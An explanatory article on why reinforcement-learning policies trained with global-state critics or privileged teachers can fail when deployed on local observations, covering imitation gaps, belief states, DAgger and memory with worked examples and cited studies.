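# Why models trained with global state information can fail when deployed on local observations alone

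## What does it mean to train on the global state and act on local observations?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions based on the information it has is called its policy. Much of this training happens in simulators, because physical robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. A simulator holds a complete description of its world at every moment, including where each object is, what each agent is doing and what lies behind a wall. This description is the global state. A robot or car in the field has only local observations, meaning whatever its own sensors pick up. Researchers often use the global state to make training easier, then deploy a policy that runs on local observations alone. This often works well, but it sometimes produces a policy far worse than the best one possible with those sensors.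 A toy problem with two doors shows how.

A prize is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. The agent receives a reward of +1 for opening the door with the prize and −1 for opening the other. It may peek first, which reduces its reward by 0.1, reveals where the prize is, and has no other effect.

A policy that sees the global state opens the correct door at once and earns +1 every time, so it never needs to peek. An agent that sees only two closed doors earns ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0 on average if it opens one straight away. If it peeks first, it earns −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, which is the best any policy limited to local observations can do.

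Suppose an engineer trains the local agent to copy the state-seeing policy from recordings. Half the recordings show the left door opening and half show the right, but the agent's view beforehand is the same two closed doors in all of them. The agent can best match the recordings by opening each door half the time, which earns 0 on average. The recordings never show peeking, so the agent doesn't learn to peek, and more recordings of the same policy would not help.

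The drop from +1 to 0 has two causes. Missing information accounts for the first 0.1, which any agent that cannot see through doors must lose. The remaining 0.9 is a failure of training, because a good local policy existed and copying did not produce it.

### Observations, histories and teams

Partial observability means that what an agent observes does not determine the state, as with the agent at the doors. Such an agent may do better by remembering its history, which is the sequence of its own past observations and actions. From this it can work out a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. At the two doors, the belief starts at 50/50, and one peek makes the agent certain.

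Peeking gives unusually reliable information. In the tiger problem, a running example in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011), the agents have to rely on imperfect hearing. A tiger waits behind one door and a treasure behind the other. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If it starts with a 50% belief that the tiger is on the left, one sound from the left should raise that belief to 85%. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, whereas a sound from the right returns it to 50%. The agent can't work out these probabilities from the latest sound alone, so a good policy has to use the history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that policies which react only to the latest observation can be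 arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

The version in Oliehoek and colleagues' article adds a second difficulty by putting two agents in the hallway. Each agent hears its own sound and does not know what the other heard. Both hear the correct side with probability 0.85 × 0.85, about 0.72, and they hear different sides roughly a quarter of the time. Opening the correct door together earns a larger reward than opening it alone. But the agents cannot compute a shared belief while they act, because that requires both agents' actions and observations and each agent has only its own. Free communication would remove this difficulty but not the first, since two noisy sounds still do not reveal for certain where the tiger is.

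The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato writes it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, with these parts:

- I is the set of agents, and S is the set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over where things start.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action **a**.
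- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is a single reward that the whole team shares.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations.
- H is the number of steps, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the current state and joint action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of anything earlier. This makes the state convenient to learn from, but a local observation usually lacks this property.

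A solution gives each agent i a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the probability of each action given that agent's history hᵢ. The team's behaviour is the product of these policies, π(**a** | **h**) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). Centralised execution drops this product form and chooses the actions jointly, using pooled information or knowledge of one another's choices. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) keeps the product form for the deployed team but allows any amount of central information during training. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and takes it to include the use of anything in training that the agents lack when they act. This extra information is usually called privileged information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CTDE the dominant approach to training cooperative teams, and describes it as more a design principle than an algorithm.

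### How the global state gets into training

One route is a critic. Actor-critic methods train two things side by side: the actor, which is the policy itself, and the critic, a learned estimate of future reward that serves only to train the actor. In outline, each update moves the actor's parameters in the direction

Q × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ).

The first factor is the critic's score for what happened, usually measured against some baseline. It determines whether the update makes the chosen action more or less likely, and how large the change is. The second factor is the change that would make that action more likely. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method in which the critic takes in the global state and every agent's action, while each actor takes in only its own history. The state appears only in Q. Engineers discard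 the critic after training.

A second route is a mixing network, best known from the algorithm QMIX. Each agent has its own network, which takes the agent's history and gives a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each action. The mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one number for the team, and training adjusts all the networks together until that number predicts the team's reward. The global state feeds small side networks that set the mixing weights. Those weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. If each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the combined choice therefore has the highest team value according to the mixer. The deployed agents keep only their own networks. Amato reports that adding the state here does not bias learning, because it supplements the histories and the agents still choose from history-based values.

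The remaining route is to train a student to copy a teacher's actions, as in the two-door story. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated car's teacher a map of the surrounding lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, then trained a student with a forward-facing camera to imitate it. A student can copy a teacher in two main ways. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on recordings of the teacher's behaviour. It suffers from covariate shift, which means that the student's small errors carry it into situations that the recordings do not contain. A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb may never have seen an example of how to come back. In DAgger, the student acts, and the teacher labels the situations the student reaches with the action the teacher would take there. Chen and colleagues used cloning first, for speed, and then DAgger. DAgger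 deals with covariate shift, but it would not help the student at the two doors, because the teacher would label the closed doors "left" or "right" and never "peek".

*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) compares a critic, which passes on information about values, with a teacher, which passes on actions and so potentially gives stronger guidance. Stronger guidance can do more harm when it depends on information the students lack. A teacher for a whole team can also choose joint actions that separate students cannot coordinate.

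In ordinary CTDE, the actor takes only the agent's own observations or history as input, in both training and deployment. Removing the critic after training therefore doesn't change the policy, which gives the same action probabilities for the same history as before. If something has gone wrong, it happened during training, when scores or labels computed from the global state pushed the policy towards actions that suit an agent who can see that state, or failed to push it towards information-gathering actions like peeking.

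*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual reassurance that central information in a critic is perfectly valid as long as the policies do not rely on it, since nobody uses the critic during execution. This ensures that the policy can run, but not that it learned the right thing. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a critic that sees the state without the histories can bias the actor's updates.

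*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) introduces the useful term "information gap" for the difference between the global state a critic sees and the history each agent has when it acts. The paper also argues that policies can over-rely on the critic and settle into coordination they cannot sustain without it. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because the critic's output was never an input to the policy and the agents already coordinated without it during training. A more defensible reading is that the critic's scores pushed the policy toward behaviour that works badly for an agent with only local information.

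### Where the practice came from

Amato traces the idea to team decision theory in the 1950s and 1960s, where it was natural to plan for the whole team and then give each member a part of the plan. Oliehoek and colleagues, in work first published in 2008, described this arrangement for Dec-POMDPs. A central planner computes the policies offline using the entire model, and each agent then carries out its policy knowing only the joint policy and its own history.

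That planner's privileged information is harmless. The planner knows all the problem's probabilities and rewards, and it uses them to compare policies that are already restricted to local histories. At the two doors, it would compare opening immediately, worth 0, with peeking first, worth 0.9, and choose to peek. Problems start when a learner learns from the actual state in each episode, which in this example is the side the prize is on.

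Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning of Decentralized Plans*, proposed training agents with information they would lack when acting. Earlier learners had trained under the same limits they would face when acting, which Kraemer and Banerjee thought needlessly hard. Stage actors rehearse with prompters and feedback that they won't have during the performance. Similarly, an observer could tell learning agents the hidden state and their teammates' last actions, as long as the agents then learned policies that didn't rely on this information.

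Their test problem has a peek of its own. Two small robots must turn until they face each other, and they must know that they do, since declaring success wrongly brings a heavy penalty. To find out, one robot has to send an infrared signal while the other waits to receive it. An agent that sees the state can simply turn and declare success. Kraemer and Banerjee pointed out that agents with only this policy would understand how to align themselves but would have no idea how to detect alignment once the observer had gone. Their algorithm therefore uses the state-seeing policy as a starting point only. In a second stage it learns values Q(s, h, **a**) that depend on both state and history, and then averages out what the agent will not know:

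Q(h, a) = Σ P(s, a⁻ | h) Q(s, h, **a**),

where a⁻ stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over every state and every choice the others might make. The deployed policy uses only the left-hand side. The journal version, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning* (2016), is one of the papers that later authors usually cite as an origin of CTDE.

Deep learning researchers had begun using the idea by 2016, and its best-known methods followed in 2017. Foerster and colleagues credited both Oliehoek's planning work and Kraemer and Banerjee's rehearsals when they presented COMA. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presented MADDPG, which gives each agent its own centralised critic, so it also works for agents with conflicting goals. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot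 Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the same asymmetry to a single robot, with a critic that saw the full state and an actor that saw camera images. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) applied the teacher version to simulated city driving.

There are good reasons to train on the global state. The state is often much smaller than the observations. In one of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, moving a particle to a target, the state is four numbers, while the image is 100 × 100 pixels in three colours, or 30,000 numbers. A critic learns much faster from the four numbers. Lowe and colleagues gave two further reasons that apply to teams of agents. First, while every agent is learning, each one's environment keeps changing for reasons it can't observe. A critic that knows every agent's actions avoids this problem, because the probabilities of the next state given all the actions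 stay fixed. Second, learning signals get noisier as the number of agents grows. Lowe and colleagues studied a game in which agents with two actions each earn a reward only if they all choose the same one. They proved that when every agent starts by choosing at random, each additional agent halves the chance that a one-sample update points in the right direction.

Chen and colleagues give a different reason for using a teacher. A model that learns to drive from camera images has to learn to see and to act at the same time, while a teacher that is given the map only has to learn to act. The teacher can then provide an action for any situation the student reaches, which a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

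When agents see the state, finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. But finding the best team policy in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the work can grow doubly exponentially. Using the state during training helps make some progress on problems that are too hard to solve exactly.

### Neighbouring problems

Simulators are also inaccurate. Their graphics look different from camera footage, and they only approximate friction and contact forces. This sim-to-real problem is separate from the problem at the two doors. Even if a simulator reproduced the doors and the prize perfectly, the copying student would still earn 0 in the real hallway, as it did in simulation. And a robot trained on camera images alone, with no privileged information, can still fail because real lighting differs from rendered lighting.

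Pinto and colleagues addressed both problems. They gave the critic the full state to speed up learning. To handle the difference in appearance, they randomised textures, lighting, camera position and depth during training, so that the real scene would look like one more variation. Their robot experiments worked, but they provide little evidence about missing information because, as Baisero and Amato observed in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021), the camera images gave a virtually complete view of the workspace. The actor and critic received different inputs, but almost nothing that mattered was hidden from the actor. Missing information does harm only when it affects which action is best. A single frame of the particle task, for example, hides the particle's velocity, but the robot's actions set that velocity directly, so the agent did not need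 to know it.

The other related case is the 0.1 that even the best local policy loses at the doors. Oliehoek and colleagues proved the general version of this for Dec-POMDPs: values computed as if the agents saw the state are at least as high as values computed as if they pooled their observations, which are at least as high as the true values for agents acting separately. Some shortfall against a teacher that sees the state is therefore normal and is not by itself evidence of bad training. The fair comparison is with the best policy that the same sensors allow. That benchmark is easy to work out for the two doors, where it is 0.9, but it is intractable to compute in a realistic Dec-POMDP. An experimenter who sees a student fall short of its teacher therefore usually cannot say how much of the shortfall better training would recover.

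## Why can a student not copy a teacher that sees more?

The student at the two doors would fail even with unlimited recordings and a network large enough to represent any policy its sensors allow. A short calculation shows what it learns instead.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines a function f that maps each state to what the student observes. When f(s) = f(s′), the two states look the same to the student, so its policy has to treat them the same way. Perfect training would find the policy that meets this condition and matches the teacher most closely on average. If even this policy differs from the teacher's, there is an imitation gap. This definition excludes errors caused by scarce data or a small network. The state includes everything that has happened so far, so f can return either the student's latest view or its whole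 history, and the result below holds for both.

### The best imitator plays the average

Write τ(a | s) for the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s, and σ(a | o) for the probability that the student takes it after observing o. The usual imitation loss is the cross-entropy

L = −E[ Σₐ τ(a | s) log σ(a | o) ],

where E averages over the situations in the training data. The loss is high when the student gives a low probability to actions the teacher takes.

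To find the student with the lowest loss, sort the training situations by what the student observes. All the states in one group share the same o, so log σ(a | o) is the same throughout the group and only the teacher's probabilities vary. Averaging those over the group gives

m(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) τ(a | s),

where P(s | o) is the share of situations with observation o in which the state was s. The group's loss is then −Σₐ m(a | o) log σ(a | o). What the teacher does in any particular state no longer appears in it. By Gibbs' inequality, a cross-entropy like this is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The best student therefore plays σ = m, the average of the teacher's action distributions over the states it cannot tell apart.

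At the two doors, the teacher's probabilities for left and right are (1, 0) in one state and (0, 1) in the other, so the student learns their average, (½, ½). If the prize were behind the left door 70% of the time, the student would open the left door 70% of the time and earn 0.16 on average. It would make poor use of the odds it had learned, since always opening the left door would earn 0.4. Peeking would still earn 0.9.

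Other loss functions give somewhat different mixtures. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Look Before You LEAP* that under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, a 70% majority becomes about 82%. This student chooses the likelier door more often, but it doesn't peek either.

### The loss that training cannot remove

A teacher that acts partly at random adds to the cross-entropy even if the student copies it perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), subtracts that part and is zero when the two distributions match. Dai and colleagues split the average divergence between teacher and student into two terms:

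E[KL(τ‖σ)] = E[KL(τ‖m)] + E[KL(m‖σ)].

Training can reduce the last term, the fitting error, to zero. The term before it doesn't contain the student's policy, so no change to the student affects it.

That fixed term is a standard quantity in information theory. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved this for a language model that learns from a copy of itself with access to a written solution. In the notation of states and observations, the lowest reachable loss is the conditional mutual information

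I(A; S | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | S, O),

where H measures uncertainty. It is the uncertainty about the teacher's action given only the student's observation, minus whatever uncertainty would remain if the state were known too.

With two closed doors and the prize equally likely to be on either side, H(A | O) = −½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69. The state determines the teacher's action, so H(A | S, O) = 0 and the lowest reachable loss is ln 2. That equals one bit, the information about which side the prize is on. A student whose loss levels off at 0.69 has reached its optimum, though an engineer might suspect a bug. In larger problems, the engineer usually can't calculate this minimum. Hossain and colleagues note that they could not evaluate it during training.

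The floor disappears in some cases where the teacher sees far more than the student. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for a zero gap:

teacher's action ⊥ teacher's observation | student's observation.

The condition means that once the student's observation is known, the rest of what the teacher sees doesn't change the probabilities of the teacher's actions. For example, a driving teacher may know the colour of every parked car behind a building, and the student can still copy it if those colours never affect its steering. In the two-door example, the condition fails before a peek and holds after one. The condition guarantees that the student can copy the teacher, but the teacher may still perform badly. A teacher that always opened the left door would have no imitation gap and would earn 0.

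### Averaged actions that suit no state

Weihs and colleagues illustrate averaging with a corridor. The goal is at one end, and the agent starts in the middle and can see only a few cells in each direction. A sensible agent walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, so its moves average out to half left and half right across the situations where the student hasn't yet seen an end. The student copies this average and wanders at random until it sees an end.

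The number of wasted steps grows quickly with the distance to the ends. If the ends are 20 steps away and the agent sees one cell to each side, a random walk takes an average of 19² = 361 steps to bring an end into view, and the agent then needs another 20 on average to reach the goal. The sensible agent needs an average of 39 steps in total. Moving steadily in one direction is correct in half the states, whereas switching between directions is never correct.

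When actions are continuous, imitating the teacher can lead the student to do something the teacher would never do. Many robot policies output a number, such as a steering angle, with a fixed amount of random spread. The best imitator of this kind outputs the average of the teacher's actions across the situations it can't tell apart. Suppose a teacher passes an obstacle on whichever side is clear, and the student can see the obstacle but not which side is clear. If each side is clear half the time, the student's best imitation is to average left and right and drive straight at the obstacle.

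Weihs and colleagues also tested whether students do worse when the teacher sees more. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, they varied how far the teacher and student could see, trained each pairing 25 times and ran every trained student through 200 episodes. Students performed almost as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but were much slower when it saw even slightly further. However, the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst students.

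### Useful actions that the teacher never takes

Averaging can only mix actions that the teacher takes in some state. If the teacher never peeks, the average probability of peeking is zero. Dai and colleagues proved that reweighting the teacher's labels can't change this, since any weighted average of zeros is zero. The student needs another signal, such as the reward, to learn to peek.

The teacher's action values would have contained that signal. Averaged over the two states, peeking first is worth 0.9 and opening either door immediately is worth 0. Averaging the action values therefore favours peeking, but averaging the teacher's choices rules it out, because those choices show only which action is best in each state, not how good the second-best action is.

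The loss can be much larger than in the two-door example. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the tiger problem in which the reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which for simplicity always gives the right answer. Ignoring discounting, an agent that listens gets a total reward of 9, while an imitator averages −45. The paper also describes a fruit-picking robot that learns from people, who judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot with only a camera would do better to turn a doubtful fruit and look at the other side, but people have no reason to demonstrate this because they can squeeze the fruit.

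*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang et al., 2023) calls a teacher "impossibly good" when its extra information lets it earn more reward than any policy without that information could. The paper also gives criteria a teacher must meet for a student to learn its own best policy from the teacher's advice alone. None of the teachers in these examples gives such advice, because they don't need the actions their students need.

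A student can also fail to learn caution for the same reason. In the "poisoned doors" task of Weihs and colleagues, one of four doors gives a reward of 1 but needs a ten-digit code, which an agent can learn over many episodes because it never changes. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, in a new random arrangement each time. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2. The student can't tell which door that is, so it imitates the teacher by opening one of the three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. Its best option is to enter the code and get 1. In the experiment, pure imitation scored −0.59, worse than the 0 scored by reinforcement learning without a teacher. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* points out that the teacher doesn't account for what the student can't see, and may therefore encourage actions that are unsafe for the student.

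Some teachers that see everything still teach the student to gather information. *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* studies robots whose task is to explore. The teacher knows the map and picks the places where a sensor would reveal most, so its demonstrations show the student where to look. Imitating it amounts to posterior sampling, which means drawing a possible world at random according to one's current belief and acting as if it were the real one. The paper proves that this is close to optimal for problems in which further observations bring diminishing returns. The student averages over the teacher's actions just as it does in the two-door example, but here averaging works because the actions being mixed are the ones the student needs.

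### Small errors that build up

Covariate shift, in which small errors carry the student beyond the teacher's recordings, does harm even when no information is hidden. Mammadov and colleagues cite a bound by Xu, Li and Yu on how much this can cost:

V(teacher) − V(student) ≤ 2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)².

V is the expected discounted reward, R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and ε is an upper limit on the average KL divergence between teacher and student over the states the teacher visits. The discount γ sets an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a mistake can happen at any step and can reduce the reward at every later step. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from about 10 steps to about 100 and makes the bound a hundred times larger.

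This is only an upper bound on the loss. Two policies can never differ by more than 2R_max / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)² / 2. At γ = 0.99, that means ε below 0.00005. The floor of 0.69 at the two doors is too high for the bound to be informative at any horizon. The usual guarantee that close imitation means good performance is therefore useful only for students that can copy the teacher almost perfectly.

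### Why more data, a larger network and DAgger are not enough

More recordings give a better estimate of the average m, and a larger network can represent it more accurately, so both reduce the fitting error. Wider coverage can also reduce the number of unfamiliar situations the student encounters, but none of these changes lowers the error floor.

A large network can get below the floor on its training data by memorising coincidences, such as a scratch on the door that happened to appear mostly when the prize was on the left. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes a similar danger in language models, and argues that the irreducible term steers training towards spurious links between the input and the hidden information. But averaged over all possible data, this term cannot affect training, because it does not depend on the student's policy. The danger comes from treating a finite set of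 examples as if every label were predictable.

A larger network does help when the information is in the student's input and the student has failed to extract it. *ViCuR* (2026) shows that a teacher's cue adds no information gap in principle if it is a function of what the student already receives. A solution to a mathematics problem is much like such a cue, since a good enough student could work it out. Hossain and colleagues cut off language models' failed attempts partway and let the models continue. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer 77% of the time with the written solution in view and 37% without it. At 4 billion parameters the figures were 67% and 50%, so the teacher's advantage fell from 40 points to 17. Extra computation would not help an agent facing two closed doors, because the information it needs is not in its input.

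DAgger is a subtler case because it changes P(s | o), the mix of states behind each observation. Consider a student in the corridor that remembers its own moves. The teacher's recordings contain only straight walks to the goal, so in them a first step to the right always means that the goal is on the right. A cloned student takes its first step at random and then keeps going, because it cannot learn from the recordings to distinguish its own guess from the teacher's informed choice. Half the time it reaches an empty end, which no recording contains. DAgger adds labels that teach it to turn round there. But DAgger also labels the early steps, when the student's past moves carry no information about the goal. Those labels split evenly between left and right, so the resulting student wanders in the middle of the corridor, although it turns round correctly at an empty end.

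A student can learn less from DAgger-style labels than from recordings of the teacher. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a student writes a string of T bits and passes if all of them are the same. It starts by choosing each bit at random, so with ten bits it passes once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's string and recommends that bit at every position, a strategy that always passes when the teacher writes the string itself. Because the last bit is independent of the random bits before it, the recommendations the student sees average to 50/50. The student already chooses that way, so it learns nothing. It would have learned to repeat its first bit, and so pass every time, from recordings of the teacher's own strings, in which all the bits are the same.

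*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compared cloning and DAgger on a simulated quadrotor flying among pillars. The teacher received each pillar's relative position, while the student received the view from a forward-facing camera. The teacher did not need the camera, so it often flew without pointing it in the direction of travel. Teachers succeeded in over 98% of flights, compared with 5% for cloned students and 8% for DAgger students. Other training methods got students with the same camera above 30%, so the missing information alone does not explain the failure. When the same group trained a robot arm to open a drawer, DAgger clearly beat cloning, though results varied widely between runs and both methods fell well short of the teachers' 100%.

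### Teaching a model to answer without looking

The November 2026 study by Dai and colleagues shows the same effects in models that answer questions about photographs. The details needed to answer a question, such as the letters on a distant sign, often take up very little of the image. In the training method they examined, the student sees the whole photograph, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part. The student answers, and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each word or word fragment, much as in DAgger.

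That part of the image made up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. The crop alone raised the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%. The crop comes from the student's own photograph, but the student's coarse encoding of the whole image loses the detail. The student can recover it with a zoom tool, which the teacher never needs to use, so zooming is the equivalent of peeking.

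Dai and colleagues tested four published students of this kind, each with 4 billion parameters, alongside the original model and their own method, LEAP.

| Model | Questions on which it zoomed | Change in accuracy when free to zoom | False claims it affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | +9.5 points | 35.1% |
| Vision-OPD | 49.7% | −6.3 | 52.5% |
| VAD | 58.7% | −2.1 | 61.0% |
| OPD-Aha | 22.8% | −2.4 | 49.2% |
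| OPD-V | 7.1% | −7.1 | 62.8% |
| LEAP | 87.3% | +0.8 | 45.3% |

Imitation did help on six benchmarks of fine visual detail, where Vision-OPD averaged 76.8%, up from 70.5% for the original model. But the students zoomed far less, and lost accuracy when zooming was optional. They could still zoom in on the right place. When the researchers forced them to zoom, they found the right region about 75% of the time, the same as the original model. In a controlled run, Dai and colleagues trained their own student on the plain crop teacher, and its use of the zoom tool fell to 48.3%. On questions it got wrong without the tool, it zoomed only slightly more often, 56.2% of the time.

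The averaging result helps explain the false claims. If a true and a false claim differ only in a detail that the student can't make out, it has to give both the same chance of a "yes", so it can't raise that chance for only one of them. The four students affirmed more true claims, by 14 to 24 points, but they also affirmed more false ones, by 14 to 28 points, and became no better at telling the two apart. Averaging doesn't explain why the answers moved towards "yes". Part of the change didn't depend on the images. When asked similar questions with no image, published students of this kind answered "yes" between 32% and 93% of the time, while the original models did so at most 3% of the time.

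LEAP uses the teacher's labels only to train what the student answers. It rewards the student for zooming in on a box that overlaps the region the teacher saw, and it trains the decision to zoom using the student's failure rate when answering directly. With either addition alone, the student zoomed in for at most a third of questions, but with both it did so for 87.3%. When correct answers were rewarded instead of overlap, the student found the relevant region only 42.5% of the time, compared with 78.6%, because the whole image stayed in view and the student could still answer correctly after zooming in on the wrong place.

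With both signals, the average across the six benchmarks reached 82.2%. On one of them, ZoomBench, the student scored 69.6% with views it chose itself and 69.5% when the researchers gave it the correct crop, so it had learned to find nearly all the information in the teacher's view. The student kept some of the teacher's unwarranted confidence. LEAP affirmed more false claims than the original model, and when the researchers masked the relevant part of the picture, it declined to answer 38.5% of the time, compared with 74% for the original model.

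## When can memory make up for what the student cannot see?

A single camera image shows where a car is but not how fast it is going. A student that remembers the previous image can work out the speed too. If the car has moved 1 metre in a tenth of a second, its speed is 10 metres per second. Memory also helps when the car goes out of view. If it passes behind a parked van, the student can expect it to be about 10 metres further on a second later. This works only if the car keeps its speed. If the driver may brake behind the van, the student can only narrow the car's position to a range, which widens the longer the car stays hidden.

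The averaging result also applies to a student with memory, but the student averages the teacher's actions only over the states consistent with its whole history. If only one state is consistent with that history, the average is the teacher's behaviour in that state, and the imitation gap disappears.

### A puck that disappears

Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, measured how much memory helps a simulated robot arm defend an air-hockey goal. The policy receives the positions of the arm, mallet and puck fifty times a second, but never the puck's velocity. In the main test, the puck's position is also hidden for 400 milliseconds. Many shots come in pairs, with the puck at almost the same point when it is hidden but heading for opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory gets identical input from both shots at that moment, so it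 must respond to both in the same way.

The teacher had no privileged information here; it received the same observations as its students. It was a recurrent agent, meaning it carried a summary of past observations from step to step, and it saved 98.2% of shots. A student limited to its latest observation saved 44.4%, a student with the last ten observations saved 86.0%, and recurrent students saved between 97.8% and 98.8%. In a separate run, erasing the teacher's memory as the puck vanished cut its save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%. A controller that knew the puck's true state saved 214 of 216 calibration shots, so agents with a good memory did nearly as well as one that knew the state.

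The ten-observation student did better than expected from its window. The window covers only about 200 milliseconds, so by the end of the blackout it contains no sightings of the puck. Fan and Obst could not tell what the student was using instead. It may have used the position of its arm, which partly reflects the moves it made while its window still contained sightings of the puck.

Memory did not remove covariate shift. An early recurrent student trained only on the teacher's recordings saved 67.1% of shots even when the puck stayed visible. After one round of DAgger-style labelling, the same design saved 98.7%.

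### Measuring what the history leaves open

Write hₜ for the history up to step t. In symbols, the agent's belief, also called its belief state, is

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ).

It can be updated one step at a time. After action aₜ₋₁ and a new observation oₜ,

bₜ(s′) ∝ O(oₜ | s′) × Σₛ T(s, aₜ₋₁, s′) bₜ₋₁(s).

The sum uses the world's dynamics to project the old belief forward in time. The factor O(oₜ | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

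Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, use two measures of what can go wrong. Decodability error is the chance that the best possible guess at the state is wrong:

Dₜ = E[1 − maxₛ bₜ(s)].

Belief contraction error is the cost of a short memory. It compares the true belief with an approximate belief b̃ₜ, which starts from equal probabilities for all states and uses only the last L observations and actions:

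Cₜ(L) = E[Σₛ |bₜ(s) − b̃ₜ(s)|].

It ranges from 0, when nothing before the window matters, to 2, when the two beliefs have no state in common.

In the single-agent tiger problem, each sound indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one sound, the decodability error, or the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, is 0.15. A second sound doesn't lower the average error. The two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, leaving a 3% chance of error, and otherwise cancel out, leaving a 50% chance, so the average is 0.745 × 0.03 + 0.255 × 0.5, or about 0.15. A third sound breaks the ties and lowers the error to 0.061.

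Suppose the agent has listened long enough that its full history leaves almost no doubt, but it remembers only the latest sound. Its approximate belief assigns 85% probability to the side that sound came from. The distance from the true belief is 0.3 if the sound was correct and 1.7 if it was wrong, so the belief contraction error is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1.7 = 0.51.

Memory doesn't help if the tiger moves to a random door before every sound, because older sounds then carry no information about where it is now.

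| | Tiger stays put | Tiger moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability error after 1, 3 and 5 sounds | 0.15, 0.061, 0.027 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Belief contraction error after long listening, remembering 1 or 3 sounds | 0.51, 0.21 | 0, 0 |

### How much a copying student can lose

Song and colleagues use these errors to limit the gap between teacher and student. With rewards scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1,

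V(teacher) − V(student) ≤ 2 Σₜ Dₜ + Σₜ Cₜ.

Here Cₜ measures the error in whatever approximate belief the student has in effect learned.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two random draws of the state. Playing the average of the teacher's actions is equivalent to drawing a state from the belief and taking the teacher's action for it. Given the history, the true state is also a random draw from the belief. The two draws can differ only if at least one misses the most likely state, and each misses it with probability 1 − maxₛ bₜ(s), so they differ with probability at most twice that. A mismatch can lose at most the whole episode's reward, which is 1, so adding these bounds over all steps gives the first sum. The second sum covers the extra mismatches that an inaccurate belief causes.

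If the decodability error is 0.001 at each of 100 steps and the student's belief is exact, the student loses at most 0.2. At 0.01 per step, the limit rises to 2, which is too large to be informative.

The errors also depend on the histories the student's own behaviour produces. A student with memory can use only the information that its copied behaviour collects, so memory cannot help a student that never learned to listen for the tiger.

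Reinforcement learning without privileged information has a guarantee that doesn't depend on decodability error, because the learner looks for actions that earn reward under uncertainty and doesn't have to match a teacher that has no uncertainty. If the observations are informative enough and the belief contraction error is small, a suitable algorithm that uses the last L observations and actions gets close to the best local policy. Its computing time can grow exponentially with L.

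### Why random dynamics leave an error that memory cannot remove

To see when each error is small, Song and colleagues introduce the perturbed Block MDP. In an ordinary Block MDP (a type of Markov decision process), every observation belongs to exactly one state, so a single look identifies the state. The perturbed version allows a probability δ of a bad observation:
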